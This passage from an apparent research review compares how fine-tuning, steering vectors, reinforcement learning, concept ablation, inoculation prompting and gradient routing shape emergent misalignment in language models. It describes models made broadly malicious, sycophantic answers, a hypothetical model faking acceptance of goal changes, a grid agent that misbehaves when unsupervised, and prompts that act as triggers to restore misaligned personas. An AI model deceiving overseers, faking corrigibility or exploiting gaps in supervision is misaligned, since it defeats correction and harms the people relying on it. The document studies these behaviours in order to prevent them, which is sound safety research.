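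Changing one MLP matrix is thus enough to cause broad misalignment. Fine-tuning other parts of the network might also cause it, and it may arise outside the MLP layers when developers train the whole network.

Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, looked for attention heads involved in emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned three copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports advice, using LoRA on both attention heads and MLP layers. For each copy, they defined a misaligned direction as the average difference between its residual stream activations on misaligned and aligned answers. They then ran the original model, replaced the output of one head at a time with that of the fine-tuned copy, and measured how far this moved the residual stream in the misaligned direction.

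Each search covered 368 heads. Three heads were among the top five for all three copies, while three random sets of five would share about 0.001 heads on average. To test whether the top five heads affected behaviour, Haseeb and Tahir replaced those heads' outputs in each fine-tuned copy with the original model's outputs.

| Fine-tuning data | Misaligned answers, no replacement | Top five heads replaced | Five random heads replaced |
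|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The random heads came from the same layers, and the last column averages ten random sets. The answers did not become less coherent. When Haseeb and Tahir transferred the outputs of the three shared heads from one copy to another, the transferred outputs had 0.59 to 1.19 times the effect of the second copy's own outputs on its preference for misaligned answers. The same medical heads hardly affected the preferences of a model fine-tuned on harmless medical advice. However, the test of generated answers used only nine prompts.

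These heads may be passing on misalignment that arises elsewhere. The replacement outputs came from a separate run of the original model, so replacing a head's output removed the effects of changes to both its own weights and the layers before it. An MLP layer could add the misaligned direction to the residual stream early in the text, and a later head could copy it to the place where the model writes its answer. The rank-1 results and the shared heads would then be two parts of one process. Haseeb and Tahir traced only heads, so their results cannot show how much the MLP layers contribute. One way to find out would be to restore the five heads' original weights without changing their inputs.

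### An experiment that would compare the two choices

There appears to be no published experiment that trains only the attention heads in one copy of a model and only the MLP layers in another, then compares how well aligned the two copies are outside the training domain. Studies of emergent misalignment commonly train both at once. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026), for example, describes LoRA adapters on every attention and MLP matrix.

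An experiment could use existing datasets with good and bad answers to the same questions in medicine, finance and sport. Researchers would fine-tune three copies of one model, the first with adapters on the attention heads, the second with adapters on the MLP layers, and the third with adapters on the heads in half the layers and on the MLP layers in the other half. The mixed version would help show whether any difference comes from the kind of component or just from training fewer weights. Researchers should give all three versions the same number of trainable values, tune each one separately, and compare them at equal loss.

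The main measurement would be the odds of an aligned answer to questions from domains unrelated to the training data. If heads-only training causes less misbehaviour when the training answers are bad, but also less improvement when they are good, it is biased towards narrow changes. Better behaviour in both cases would be evidence of a bias towards good behaviour itself. The starting model should already misbehave fairly often, so that it has room to improve.

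Another dataset should test the case that the heads-versus-MLP example came from. All its training answers would be both true and what the user wants to hear, and its test questions would have true answers that the user does not want to hear.

With three versions, three domains, good and bad answers, and ten random seeds, the main experiment needs 180 training runs. The runs in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* took 20 to 75 minutes each on a single GPU, so 180 similar runs would take 60 to 225 GPU-hours, plus time for tuning and testing. The researchers should also repeat the experiment on a second family of models, because even the protection of other abilities that Zhu and colleagues found was much weaker in LLaVA-NeXT than in the other two models.

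## Do smaller or more restricted updates generalise better than ordinary fine-tuning?

Training only the attention heads can still leave hundreds of millions of weights free to change, while other methods restrict an update to a few thousand numbers or even a single vector. These smaller updates might generalise better because they have less capacity to fit accidental features of the training examples. The evidence is mixed. Some small updates do less damage to a model's other abilities, but in a comparison across 500 concepts, simple steering vectors controlled a model's answers much less well than ordinary fine-tuning. An update that is small in the number of values it changes can also have a large effect on the model's outputs.

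### How a steering vector works

To make a contrastive steering vector, researchers start with pairs of texts. Both texts in a pair contain the same question, but one ends with a sycophantic answer and the other with an honest one. The researchers run the model on each text and record the residual stream, h, at one layer and one token position near the end. With N pairs, the vector is the average difference:

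v = (1/N) Σ (h for the sycophantic text − h for the honest text).

*PCA-guided Activation Scaling for Monotonic Bidirectional Control over LLM Sycophancy* (2026) then rescales v to a length of 1. While the model writes an answer, the method adds αv to the stream at every token position of that layer. A positive α should make the model more sycophantic, and a negative α less. The procedure needs no gradient descent.

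Suppose the stream has only two numbers, one for agreement with the user and one for whether the model chose option A or B. If the sycophantic answer is A in one pair and B in the other, the differences might be (2, 1) and (2, −1), which average to (2, 0), so the effect of the letter cancels. If the sycophantic answer were A in both pairs, the average would be (2, 1), and the vector would also push the model towards choosing A. A steering vector can therefore pick up an unintended feature of the examples, just as fine-tuning can.

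### Why this is close to a rank-1 LoRA

A rank-1 LoRA adapter, such as the single-matrix adapter that produced emergent misalignment, adds the vector (a · h)b. The direction b is fixed, and its strength a · h depends on the text. If a · h is almost the same for every input, the adapter works almost like a steering vector, which adds the same vector every time.

A developer can make a rank-1 LoRA adapter act as a steering vector without training it. Language models' activations tend to have a few outlier directions, in which the values are very large and hardly vary between inputs. If the developer points a along one of these directions and scales it, a · h can stay within about 0.06 of 1, according to one estimate. The developer can then set b to the steering vector. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (Adila, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) similarly describes an activation update as a rank-1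 LoRA update constrained to a single direction.

A fixed steering vector imitates LoRA less well than LoRA imitates a fixed vector. LoRA can learn to add b when the text is about medicine and not otherwise, for example, whereas steering adds the same vector whatever the subject, although later layers may respond to it differently in different contexts. This biases steering towards broad changes.

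Steering also differs from fine-tuning in how the change is calculated. Many fine-tuning methods could produce the same vector, for instance by training a bias term (a constant that a layer adds to its output). But gradient descent adjusts parameters to lower the training loss, while the contrastive method takes an average. If steering generalises better, the reason could be either the restriction to one vector or the way that vector is calculated.

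### The dispute over sycophancy

Alex Turner, Nina Panickssery (then Nina Rimsky) and colleagues compared steering with fine-tuning on Llama 2 7B Chat. They used the same multiple-choice questions to compute a sycophancy vector and to fine-tune the model towards either the sycophantic or the honest option. The fine-tuned models chose the trained option on more than 95% of held-out multiple-choice questions. The researchers then asked open-ended questions and had Claude 2 judge whether each answer was sycophantic.

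| Fine-tuned towards | Vector subtracted | No vector | Vector added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 6% | 12.5% | 32.5% |
| Neither (original model) | 1% | 8% | 22% |
| Honesty | 2% | 2% | 10% |

The vector increased sycophancy more than fine-tuning did. Fine-tuning alone multiplied the odds of a sycophantic answer by 1.6, the vector alone by 3.2, and both together by 5.5, which is close to the product of the separate effects. This supports Turner's claim that the two methods "stack".

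The dispute with Ryan Greenblatt began over reducing sycophancy. Turner praised Panickssery's first results for substantially reducing it beyond what Meta's own fine-tuning had achieved. Greenblatt expected ordinary training to remove most sycophancy of this kind, and guessed that Meta had not trained against it.

The table's bottom row fits his expectation. Fine-tuning towards honesty lowered the rate from 8% to 2%, and also subtracting the vector made no further difference. One critic concluded that Greenblatt had been right. Turner replied that he had predicted only that the benefits would stack. He said the test could not show this because each method alone already brought the rate near zero. He offered to repeat the experiment on harder questions, and said he would edit his post so that it no longer singled out Greenblatt. The difference between 1% and 2% is too small to show which method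 reduces sycophancy more, since it would be only two answers in a test with 200.

Greenblatt also conceded that he had not appreciated that contrasting pairs of answers removes noise. He later made a concession about sample efficiency, assuming that the comparisons with LoRA had not used poor learning rates. He did not extend it to generalisation, because moving from multiple-choice questions to free answers did not seem to him much like learning from a weak supervisor.

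Turner's explanation for the advantage of steering is that it can learn more from examples the model already answers confidently. If a model gives option A a probability of p, the slope of its log-probability with respect to A's score is 1 − p. At p = 0.99, the slope is 0.01, so fine-tuning on that question barely changes the model. A steering vector still includes the whole difference between the model's activations when it chooses A and when it chooses B.

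A commenter suggested that the improvement might have little to do with steering itself. The contrastive method gives every pair equal weight, while fine-tuning does not, so reweighting the fine-tuning examples might produce some or most of the improvement. Greenblatt suggested direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to prefer one answer in a pair over the other. Neither change would make the update smaller, so if they closed the gap, the advantage would come from how the method uses its data.

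*Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023) reports that the effects of fine-tuning on multiple-choice questions about sycophancy did not carry over to open-ended answers, while the effects of steering did for every behaviour tested. It suggests that steering may generalise better because it uses representations the model already has. But the sign of the vector did not always predict the effect. Without a system prompt, subtracting the sycophancy vector lowered one sycophancy score from 0.63 to 0.56, but adding it also lowered the score, to 0.60. Adding a refusal vector to a fine-tuned model lowered its refusal score. A developer who wants predictable control would have to understand such reversals before relying on steering.

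### Using concepts the model already has

Panickssery later became more doubtful about steering in general. It seemed naive to her to adjust a trained model's activations by hand when developers could find better data or change the reward. But she saw one good reason to continue, which was that a model forms its concepts over an enormous amount of training, and developers may not know how to express them in a prompt or a dataset. Steering in terms of those concepts may sometimes be the cleanest way to change the model's behaviour.

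Another participant thought this applied to features from a sparse autoencoder, but not obviously to vectors from contrasting prompts. Panickssery replied that contrastive vectors might also come closer to the model's natural features than training on the same prompts would, because they have "fewer degrees of freedom with the correct inductive bias". She offered this only as a possibility and wanted to look for research on it.

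In the earlier example, such a vector would change the general trait g and leave the medical habit n unchanged. That helps only if g is the trait the developers want. Turner himself warned that a vector labelled "corrigibility" (willingness to accept correction) might not produce the kind of corrigibility researchers have in mind.

The discussion of Turner's post also included a case where steering might help with deception. Suppose a misaligned model pretends to accept changes to its goals. When developers ask whether they may change a goal, it already answers yes, so fine-tuning it to say yes may only reinforce the pretence. A contrastive vector compares the model's activations after yes with those after no. The difference might include what the model intends, or it might reflect only agreement versus refusal, in which case adding the vector would just make the model agree more readily.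 The example is hypothetical, and the sycophancy experiment could not test it because nobody had reason to think that Llama 2 was hiding its goals.

### A larger comparison

In *AXBENCH*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared steering, prompting and fine-tuning on the 2-billion-weight and 9-billion-weight versions of Gemma 2. The task was to make a model include a given concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, in its answers to ordinary requests. They used 500 concepts, with 144 training examples for each. A language model gave every answer three scores from 0 to 2, for the presence of the concept, for following the request and for fluency.

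The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three,

3 / (1/concept + 1/request + 1/fluency),

and is zero if any of them is zero. Scores of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, while 2, 2 and 0 give 0, so a method gets no credit for mentioning the bridge in an answer that ignores the request. For each steering method and concept, Wu and colleagues chose the best steering strength on half of the requests and tested it on the other half.

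| Method | What it changes | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | The input text | 0.894 |
| LoReFT | Activations, through a trained low-rank function | 0.741 |
| Full fine-tuning | All weights | 0.676 |
| LoRA | Weights, through trained low-rank matrices | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | Activations, by adding one trained vector | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | Activations, by adding one averaged vector | 0.239 |
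| Sparse autoencoder | Activations, by adding one feature's vector | 0.165 |
| Supervised steering vector | Activations, by adding one trained vector | 0.026 |

The difference-in-means method, which is close to the contrastive method in the sycophancy experiment, did far worse than fine-tuning. A prompt did best. Full fine-tuning was scored only on the smaller model and 20 concepts, but on that model it still scored well above difference-in-means.

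The last four methods all add a single vector, yet their scores range from 0.026 to 0.543, so the size of the update cannot explain the difference. ReFT-r1 trains its vector to recognise and produce a concept at the same time, whereas the supervised steering vector is trained only to make the example responses more probable. Methods with more trainable parameters did not always do better either. On the smaller model, LoReFT averaged about 0.71, compared with 0.68 for full fine-tuning and 0.64 for LoRA.

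The results also complicate the idea of steering with a model's own concepts, because a direction can detect a concept accurately without being a good way to produce it. Difference in means was among the best methods for detecting whether a text contained a concept, scoring 0.942, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Stronger steering made answers follow the user's request less well, whichever method supplied the vector.

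These findings do not directly contradict the sycophancy experiment. Many of the benchmark's concepts came from automatic labels that tend to describe particular words, while sycophancy is a broad trait. The fine-tuned models were also trained on full responses and tested on writing them, so they did not have to generalise from multiple choice to free answers. The benchmark is good evidence of how well each method controls a model, but it does not test honesty or what happens when the examples contain a supervisor's mistakes.

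### Vectors for a few attention heads

In *LOFIT*, Yin, Ye and Durrett (2024) restricted training to a small set of attention heads. They first trained scaling factors for the outputs of all the heads, with a penalty that kept most factors small, and picked the heads with the largest factors. They then discarded the factors and trained a vector for each chosen head to add to its output. The main experiments on Llama 2 7B used 32 of its 1,024 heads.

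Training the vectors worked much better than computing them from activations. LoFiT raised accuracy on multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA from 28.4% to 58.1%, while Inference-Time Intervention, which adds the average difference between truthful and untruthful activations to selected attention heads, reached 33.4%. Using about 100 heads, LoFiT trained about 12,000 parameters and did about as well across truthfulness and reasoning tasks as LoRA, which trained 4.2 million.

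The choice of heads mattered. When Yin and colleagues trained vectors for truthfulness on heads they had selected for a task about edited facts, Llama 2 7B scored 45.8%, about the same as with random heads. So particular heads are somewhat connected to truthfulness. But Yin and colleagues found those heads by training on the task, and the best heads were in different layers in different models. A developer could not have identified them just from knowing what attention heads do.

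Yin and colleagues also trained Llama 2 7B Chat on TruthfulQA and then tested it on three question sets outside the training task, covering trivia, web searches and academic subjects.

| Method | TruthfulQA accuracy | Average on the other tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33.7% | 60.0% |
| Inference-Time Intervention | 40.0% | 56.9% |
| LoRA | 51.3% | 58.8% |
| LoFiT | 54.5% | 60.5% |

LoFiT learned more than LoRA and kept more of the model's other knowledge, as supporters of small updates would predict, but the differences are small and come from a single training task. Inference-Time Intervention, which like LoFiT adds vectors to a few attention heads, improved truthfulness the least and lost the most on the other tests.

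In another test, GPT-4 judged free-form answers to TruthfulQA questions. After training on pairs of truthful and untruthful answers, Llama 2 7B answered truthfully 67.2% of the time with LoFiT and 64.3% with LoRA, up from 35.7% before training. LoRA, the larger update, therefore generalised to free-form answers almost as well as LoFiT. The failure of fine-tuning in the sycophancy experiment may have had more to do with training on the letters A and B than with the size of the update.

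### Where to steer, and what stacks

Adila and colleagues worked out when a change to activations can imitate a change to weights. For small changes, altering the residual stream just before an MLP layer can have much the same effect as training W_gate and W_up, the matrices that detect features. It cannot generally reproduce a change to W_down, which writes the result. Altering the MLP layer's output can reproduce that change, but it leaves out whatever bypasses the layer in the residual stream. In a small Llama model, the MLP output accounted for only 40% to 70% of what left each block.

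In *Activation Steering vs. Finetuning*, Adila and Cooper put their adapters after the whole block, where the MLP output has rejoined the residual stream. An extreme case shows the advantage. If an MLP layer always outputs zero, an adapter that reads only that output can only add a fixed vector, whereas an adapter after the block can still respond to the text.

The adapters change

h to h + W₂φ(W₁h),

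where W₁ compresses the stream to a few dimensions, W₂ expands it again, and φ is either a non-linear function or nothing at all. They contain about 0.04% as many numbers as the model. Over six tests of reasoning and comprehension, they came within 1 percentage point of full fine-tuning on average. For Llama 3.2 1B, the gap was 0.2 points, compared with 2.2 for LoRA, although LoRA did better than the adapters on the larger Qwen 3 4B. Even a fixed trained vector in every layer brought Llama 3.1 8B within about 2 points of full fine-tuning.

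These steering results are much better than those of Wu and colleagues, but the vectors and adapters were trained on each task, not computed by averaging activations. The test questions were new but came from the same tasks. The results therefore show that a very small update can be enough to learn a task, but they don't show how the model would behave outside it.

The same work helps explain when combining steering with fine-tuning can achieve what neither can alone. Suppose the residual stream x enters an MLP layer that computes F(x), so the block outputs x + F(x), and a task requires 2x + 3F(x). Training W_down can change F(x) but not x. A linear adapter after the block can double the sum, but if x and F(x) lie in the same direction, it cannot scale them separately. Together they can produce the required output, because training can raise F(x) to 1.5F(x) and the adapter can then double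 the sum.

When Adila and colleagues trained LoRA and the adapter together, the two tended to learn the same directions, so combining them added little. The researchers then forced the adapter to write only in directions at right angles to LoRA's. Across three models and three tasks, this combination beat a LoRA adapter of similar total size in five cases, tied in one and lost in three. Most of the differences were below 1 point. Combining the two methods can therefore improve accuracy, but not reliably, and usually only slightly.

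### Reinforcement learning and small changes in output

Reinforcement learning can change every weight, but the model learns only from answers it writes itself. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) tested whether this makes the model forget less than supervised fine-tuning does. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on maths, chemistry or the use of software tools, with the same prompts for both methods. The reinforcement learning reward depended only on success, and there was no KL penalty. They trained dozens of models with different settings for each method, then compared the methods' best trade-offs between scores on the new task and scores on six older tests.

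With reinforcement learning, scores on the older tests barely changed as the model improved on the new task. With supervised fine-tuning, the model reached similar performance on the new task but lost a substantial part of its older abilities. The loss was greatest when the new task was maths, where even a small gain came with a sharp drop on the older tests.

To find the reason, Shenfeld and colleagues built a small task on which they could train a network to completion. The network is given a picture of a handwritten digit and has to name any even digit if the one shown is even, or any odd digit if it is odd. Suppose that, given a 4, the network initially answers "4" half the time, "8" a tenth of the time and an odd digit otherwise. Any mixture of even answers would be perfect, but some mixtures are much further than others from the network's original answers.

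| How the trained network answers | KL divergence from the original |
|---|---|
| "4" five times in six, "8" otherwise | log(1/0.6) ≈ 0.51 |
| Always "8" | log(1/0.1) ≈ 2.30 |

Reinforcement learning tends towards the first solution, which keeps the original odds between correct answers, as in the earlier example with honest and flattering answers. Supervised fine-tuning learns to match its labels, so it will learn the second solution if the labels always use 8. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under simplifying assumptions, reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward converges to the closest successful policy that the model can represent.

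A curve based on KL divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in the digit task (R² = 0.96) and 71% in the language models. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on the method, reports only the higher figure. The best predictor was the divergence from the original model's probabilities to the new one's, which is the opposite direction from the one in the theorem. In the digit task, though, the theorem's direction did almost as well, at 93%.

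The size of the weight changes was a much poorer guide, explaining between 34% and 58% of the variation in the digit task. All the methods, including reinforcement learning, made full-rank changes to the weights. Reinforcement learning had appeared to change only a few weights, but this pattern disappeared when Shenfeld and colleagues stored the numbers more precisely. Its updates have a small effect on outputs, whereas LoRA and steering limit the form of the update. An update's rank does not determine how much it changes behaviour, since a rank-1 adapter can make a model broadly malicious and a full-rank update can leave most of its behaviour intact.

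Unlike supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning also penalises wrong answers, and Lai and colleagues had proposed that this is why it forgets less. Shenfeld and colleagues used the chemistry task to test the effect of penalties separately from the effect of where the answers come from. Training only on the model's own correct answers, without penalties, behaved like ordinary reinforcement learning. Penalising wrong answers from another model caused about as much forgetting as supervised fine-tuning. This suggests that reinforcement learning forgets less because it trains on the model's own answers.

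Supervised fine-tuning can have the same advantage if developers choose its labels well. In the digit task, Shenfeld and colleagues calculated the labels closest to the original network's answers, and training on them caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. Supervised training on answers from a network already trained with reinforcement learning matched that network's trade-off. The bias therefore depends more on the training data than on the algorithm, at least in this small task. Shenfeld and colleagues do not know whether the relationship holds for the largest models, or why a larger divergence on one task disrupts others.

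### Staying close to a badly behaved model

Staying close to the starting model is useful if that model behaves well. Five of the six older tests measured abilities such as common-sense reasoning and writing code, which developers nearly always want to keep, but they may not want to keep the model's conduct. If the model usually flatters people, reinforcement learning with a reward that accepts both flattery and honesty creates no pressure to change that.

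If raters accept only honest answers, the only successful policy is to always be honest, however far that is from the starting point. The preference for small changes therefore decides the outcome only when raters cannot tell honest answers from dishonest ones. In that case, supervised fine-tuning on honest answers from a trusted source could do better because it moves the model further.

Even a well-behaved starting model can become broadly misaligned. The theorem measures closeness to the original model only on the training prompts. If two policies give the same bad medical advice, but one is also malicious about everything else, then on medical training prompts they are equally far from the original model, and the theorem gives no reason to expect the narrower one. Wang and colleagues produced broad misalignment in o3-mini with reinforcement learning that rewarded inaccurate answers.

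Researchers could test this dependence on the starting model by making an honest version and a sycophantic version of the same model. They would train one copy of each version with reinforcement learning and another with supervised fine-tuning, using the same maths problems, and then count sycophantic answers to unrelated questions. If the bias works as Shenfeld and colleagues describe, each version should keep more of its original honesty or sycophancy after reinforcement learning than after supervised fine-tuning.

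## Can training be designed to favour the intended behaviour?

Freezing the MLP layers, lowering the rank of an adapter and keeping a model's outputs close to those of the original model all restrict training without targeting any particular behaviour. Developers who know which bad behaviour to expect can target it more directly. They can find where the model represents that behaviour, or describe it in a prompt, and then set up training so that the behaviour no longer helps the model fit the training examples.

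In the earlier example, a model's tendency to give bad advice is 10g + n in medicine and 10g on every other subject. Training on bad medical advice therefore mostly raises the general trait g. Developers could keep the finished model from having a higher g by blocking changes to g, by supplying its effect in some other way during training, or by letting it grow and deleting it afterwards.

### Removing a concept

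*Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning* (Helena Casademunt and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for blocking such changes, called concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT). The researchers first fine-tune a model in the ordinary way and record how its activations change. They use principal component analysis to find the main directions of change, then read texts that score high or low on each one to decide which represent unwanted concepts. For models trained on insecure code, these included directions that respond to text about crime, violence or secrets. Features from a sparse autoencoder can be used instead of principal components.

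The researchers then return to the original model and fine-tune it on the same data while removing the chosen directions. For a direction v of length 1, they replace the activations h with

h − (h · v)v.

If h is (3, 4) and v is (1, 0), the result is (0, 4). The first number no longer reaches later layers, so changing it cannot lower the loss, and its gradient is zero. In the example with g and n, this leaves n as the only way to fit the medical examples, and training ends at g = 0 and n = 2. After training, the model runs with nothing removed.

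After training on insecure code, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct was 18 times less misaligned with CAFT using principal components than with ordinary training, and Mistral-Small-24B-Instruct was 6 times less misaligned. Both models still learned to write insecure code. To check whether they had simply learned less overall, the researchers compared them with models trained on fewer examples. The CAFT models were much less misaligned at the same level of code vulnerability. Removing the directions people had picked out by reading also worked better than removing random directions or the largest ones.

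The researchers also tried CAFT on multiple-choice tasks in which a misleading cue predicted the right answer in every training example. In one task, the model had to choose a pronoun by grammar, although a stereotype about a profession always gave the same answer in training. In another, each prompt contained two questions on different topics, and the model had to ignore one of them. After ordinary fine-tuning, models usually failed when the cue pointed to the wrong answer. CAFT raised accuracy from near 0% to near 100% in some cases. CAFT did not work when the model had to tell a question about subject-verb agreement from one about pronouns, because the researchers could not find separate features for such similar ideas. Features for honesty and politeness might be just as hard to separate.

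Researchers do not fully understand why CAFT works. One commenter pointed out that zero is an arbitrary replacement value. If a well-behaved model starts with 10g = −1, replacing this with zero makes the model slightly worse during training, so it has less bad behaviour left to learn. One of the researchers tested this explanation by removing the directions from the activations while leaving the gradients alone. Misalignment fell nearly as much as with full CAFT in one model but did not fall at all in the other, where blocking only the gradients recovered most of the benefit. CAFT therefore seems to work in different ways in different models, and nobody can yet predict whether changing the activations or blocking the gradients will matter more.

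### Steering towards the bad trait

Preventative steering deliberately pushes a model towards bad behaviour during training. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025) explain and test this method in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*. Researchers make a steering vector by contrasting a model's answers under an "evil" system prompt with its answers under a helpful one. They add a multiple of this vector to one layer's activations throughout fine-tuning, and stop when training ends.

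Suppose the vector adds 2 to the tendency to give bad advice. The model then fits the bad medical examples from the start, so training changes neither g nor n. Removing the vector returns the tendency to zero on all subjects. If the vector adds only 1, the weights still have to learn half of the tendency. If it adds 3, it overshoots, and training pushes g below zero to compensate.

In this example the model does not learn the medical habit either, and Kaczér and colleagues saw something similar when they trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on subtly harmful legal advice. Without steering, 22.7% of its answers to new legal questions were misaligned, compared with 3.9% when they steered the model during training. With insecure code, steering left the habit almost unchanged. A general "evil" vector may not supply the specific skill of writing security flaws, which the weights would then still have to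 learn. Losing the narrow habit is a benefit if developers want no bad advice on any subject, but a drawback if the training data combine the bad trait with something they want the model to learn.

Steering also worked badly in reinforcement learning. Ordinary training raised a smaller Qwen model's accuracy on maths problems from 66.3% to 90.7%. When the model was trained with a weak "evil" vector, its accuracy ended at 66.0%, and with a strong one at 38.3%. In reinforcement learning, the steered model learns from its own answers, so it probably did worse because the vector left it with fewer correct answers to reinforce.

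CAFT and preventative steering suit different problems. According to one of the CAFT researchers, preventative steering could work with any vector that produces similar bad behaviour, even one that ordinary training would not have used. If CAFT works by blocking gradients, developers have to find the directions that training would use. But CAFT is the more natural choice when a model should ignore a kind of information, such as the gender associated with a profession, whether that gender is male or female.

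### Asking for the bad trait in a prompt

Developers can do something similar without directly changing the model's activations, using a method called inoculation prompting. During training, they add a system prompt that asks for the unwanted trait, and they leave it out afterwards. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on maths answers that were all in Spanish and all in capital letters. The model learned both habits and carried them into ordinary conversations. But when the training prompt was "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English, still often in capitals. When the training prompt was about capitals, it answered in Spanish and hardly ever used capitals.

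Tan and colleagues suggest that the prompt makes the trait less surprising, which reduces the pressure on the model to change in general. As Alex Turner pointed out in the dispute over sycophancy, fine-tuning barely changes a model that already gives the training answer confidently. If the prompt raises the probability of Spanish from 1% to 99%, the pressure to learn Spanish becomes about a hundred times weaker. Because the prompt does not mention capitals, the pressure to learn them stays high.

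Another of their experiments supports this explanation. They first taught Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct that a character called Bob speaks Spanish and one called Alice writes in capitals. The prompt "You are Bob" then worked about as well as an explicit prompt about Spanish, because the model already associated Bob with Spanish. The prompt "You are Alice" had a weaker effect, and it is unclear why.

The same method greatly reduced emergent misalignment. Tan and colleagues used the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" with three datasets: insecure code, reward hacking, and statements of odd taste, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. In all three cases the model kept its narrow habit but rarely misbehaved elsewhere. The effect depended on the prompt's meaning. A prompt describing the model as often making subtle errors in code also worked, but a similar one that mentioned code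 and not errors did not. For insecure code, prompts that mentioned malice worked better than prompts that mentioned only evil.

The main weakness of inoculation is that a model can learn to misbehave whenever it sees a prompt like the one in training. This rule fits the training examples as well as the intended one does. After Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the "malicious, evil" prompt, harmless prompts such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI" brought back misaligned answers. These prompts had no such effect on the original model or on one trained on secure code.

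In a stranger case, the training data combined 90 answers that matched facts about Adolf Hitler with 3,000 ordinary examples. Without inoculation, the model called itself Hitler 31% of the time when a prompt used the same formatting as those 90 answers. Ten models were then trained with the inoculation prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Seven of the ten claimed to be Hitler at most 1% of the time with no system prompt, but they nearly always did when given the training prompt. Even "Never adopt any unexpected characters" often brought the persona back. With a different inoculation prompt, a much narrower range of prompts triggered the persona, so the size of this problem is hard to predict.

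Anthropic has had better results, according to Dubiński and colleagues, who say the company reported that inoculation reduced emergent misalignment by 75% to 90% in its reinforcement learning and that it had started using the method to train Claude. Dubiński and colleagues looked for reasons in small supervised experiments. One possible reason is that in reinforcement learning a model learns from its own answers. After GPT-4.1 was trained to give wrong answers to trivia questions, it gave misaligned answers under the training prompt 11.6% of the time if the training answers were its own, and 21.6% if they came from another model. Written reasoning may also help. For DeepSeek-V3.1, training on answers with reasoning lowered the rate from 18.4% to 3.1%. But the rate also fell to 6.3% when they deleted the reasoning and kept only the markers around it, so the content of the reasoning explains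 only part of the drop.

### Choosing where a behaviour forms

With gradient routing, developers decide in advance which part of a network will learn a behaviour, whereas a developer who trains only the attention heads has to guess what those heads compute. In *Gradient Routing* (2024), Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues multiply the gradients from each training example by a mask, usually of ones and zeros, where a zero prevents the example from changing a given part of the network. The masks do not affect the network's outputs, so every part still contributes to every prediction. After training, developers can delete the part that learned the unwanted behaviour.

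Unlike deleting the bad examples, this can work when developers have labelled only some of them. Suppose the strength of a bad tendency is the sum of two weights, r and o, which start at zero, and training pushes that sum towards 2. Half of the bad examples are labelled and change only r, while the unlabelled half change both weights equally. Over many small steps r moves twice as far as o, and training ends at r = 4/3 and o = 2/3. Deleting r then removes two-thirds of the bad tendency. If the developers had instead deleted the labelled examples, the unlabelled ones would still have raised the sum to 2.

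Cloud and colleagues call this effect "absorption". In one experiment, they routed only the word "California" to one of the numbers in a language model's residual stream, but words such as "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento" also became associated with that number.

They also trained a small model on children's stories and tried to make it forget those about forests and trees. When only some of these stories had labels, routing and deletion reduced the model's ability to predict forest stories more than filtering out the labelled ones did. The model also became worse at predicting other stories, especially when they routed a lot of data. In a larger model, with 0.7 billion weights, they routed 20 words connected with virology. Deleting the routed part badly damaged the whole model, but a little further training repaired most of the general damage. After brief retraining on two biology texts,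 the model's loss on similar texts was still 0.18 higher than before the deletion, compared with 0.03 higher on ordinary text.

In the experiment most relevant to alignment, an agent moves around a 5 × 5 grid that contains a diamond, which it should reach, and a ghost, which it should avoid. The supervisor can only sometimes tell which of the two the agent reached, and the agent can see in advance whether the supervisor will know. Ordinary reinforcement learning penalised the agent for reaching the ghost when the supervisor could tell. The trained agent avoided the ghost in those cases, but went to it in the others when it was close.

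Cloud and colleagues then gave the network one module for diamonds and one for ghosts. They updated only the matching module when the supervisor could see the outcome, and the whole network in other episodes. After training, they used only the diamond module. With oversight of 5% of the squares, this agent did about as well as agents trained by other methods with six times as much oversight. This is close to the case that worried Greenblatt, where raters cannot identify the bad behaviour, except that here the supervisor could identify a few instances.

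Gradient routing ties a kind of behaviour to a specific part of the network, which choosing between heads and MLP layers does not do. However, the grid is a very simple environment, and the method is sensitive to which data developers route and where they route it. It also requires the model to still behave sensibly after developers delete part of it, which is not guaranteed.

### Comparison with general restraints

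Developers can also restrain training without targeting a particular trait. Kaczér and colleagues compared two such methods, a KL penalty and mixing harmless conversations into the training data, with preventative steering and inoculation. They fine-tuned two Qwen2.5 models on harmful code and harmful legal, medical and security advice. They counted a method as good if it kept the bad behaviour from spreading but let the model learn what the training examples taught. The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers, averaged over the four datasets.

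| Method | 7B model, general questions | 7B model, trained subject | 32B model, general questions | 32B model, trained subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 18.8 | 35.7 | 30.3 | 44.4 |
| KL penalty | 1.6 | 19.2 | 2.8 | 18.7 |
| Preventative steering | 0.8 | 22.8 | 0.6 | 13.1 |
| Inoculation prompting | 11.5 | 34.6 | 4.5 | 31.7 |
| 5% harmless data, chosen at random | 2.2 | 35.5 | 5.2 | 41.2 |
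| 5% harmless data, specially selected | 1.0 | 36.3 | 4.5 | 40.7 |

Each result comes from a single training run, so small differences mean little. Another restraint, which penalises changes in the model's activations, had almost no effect on the smaller model.

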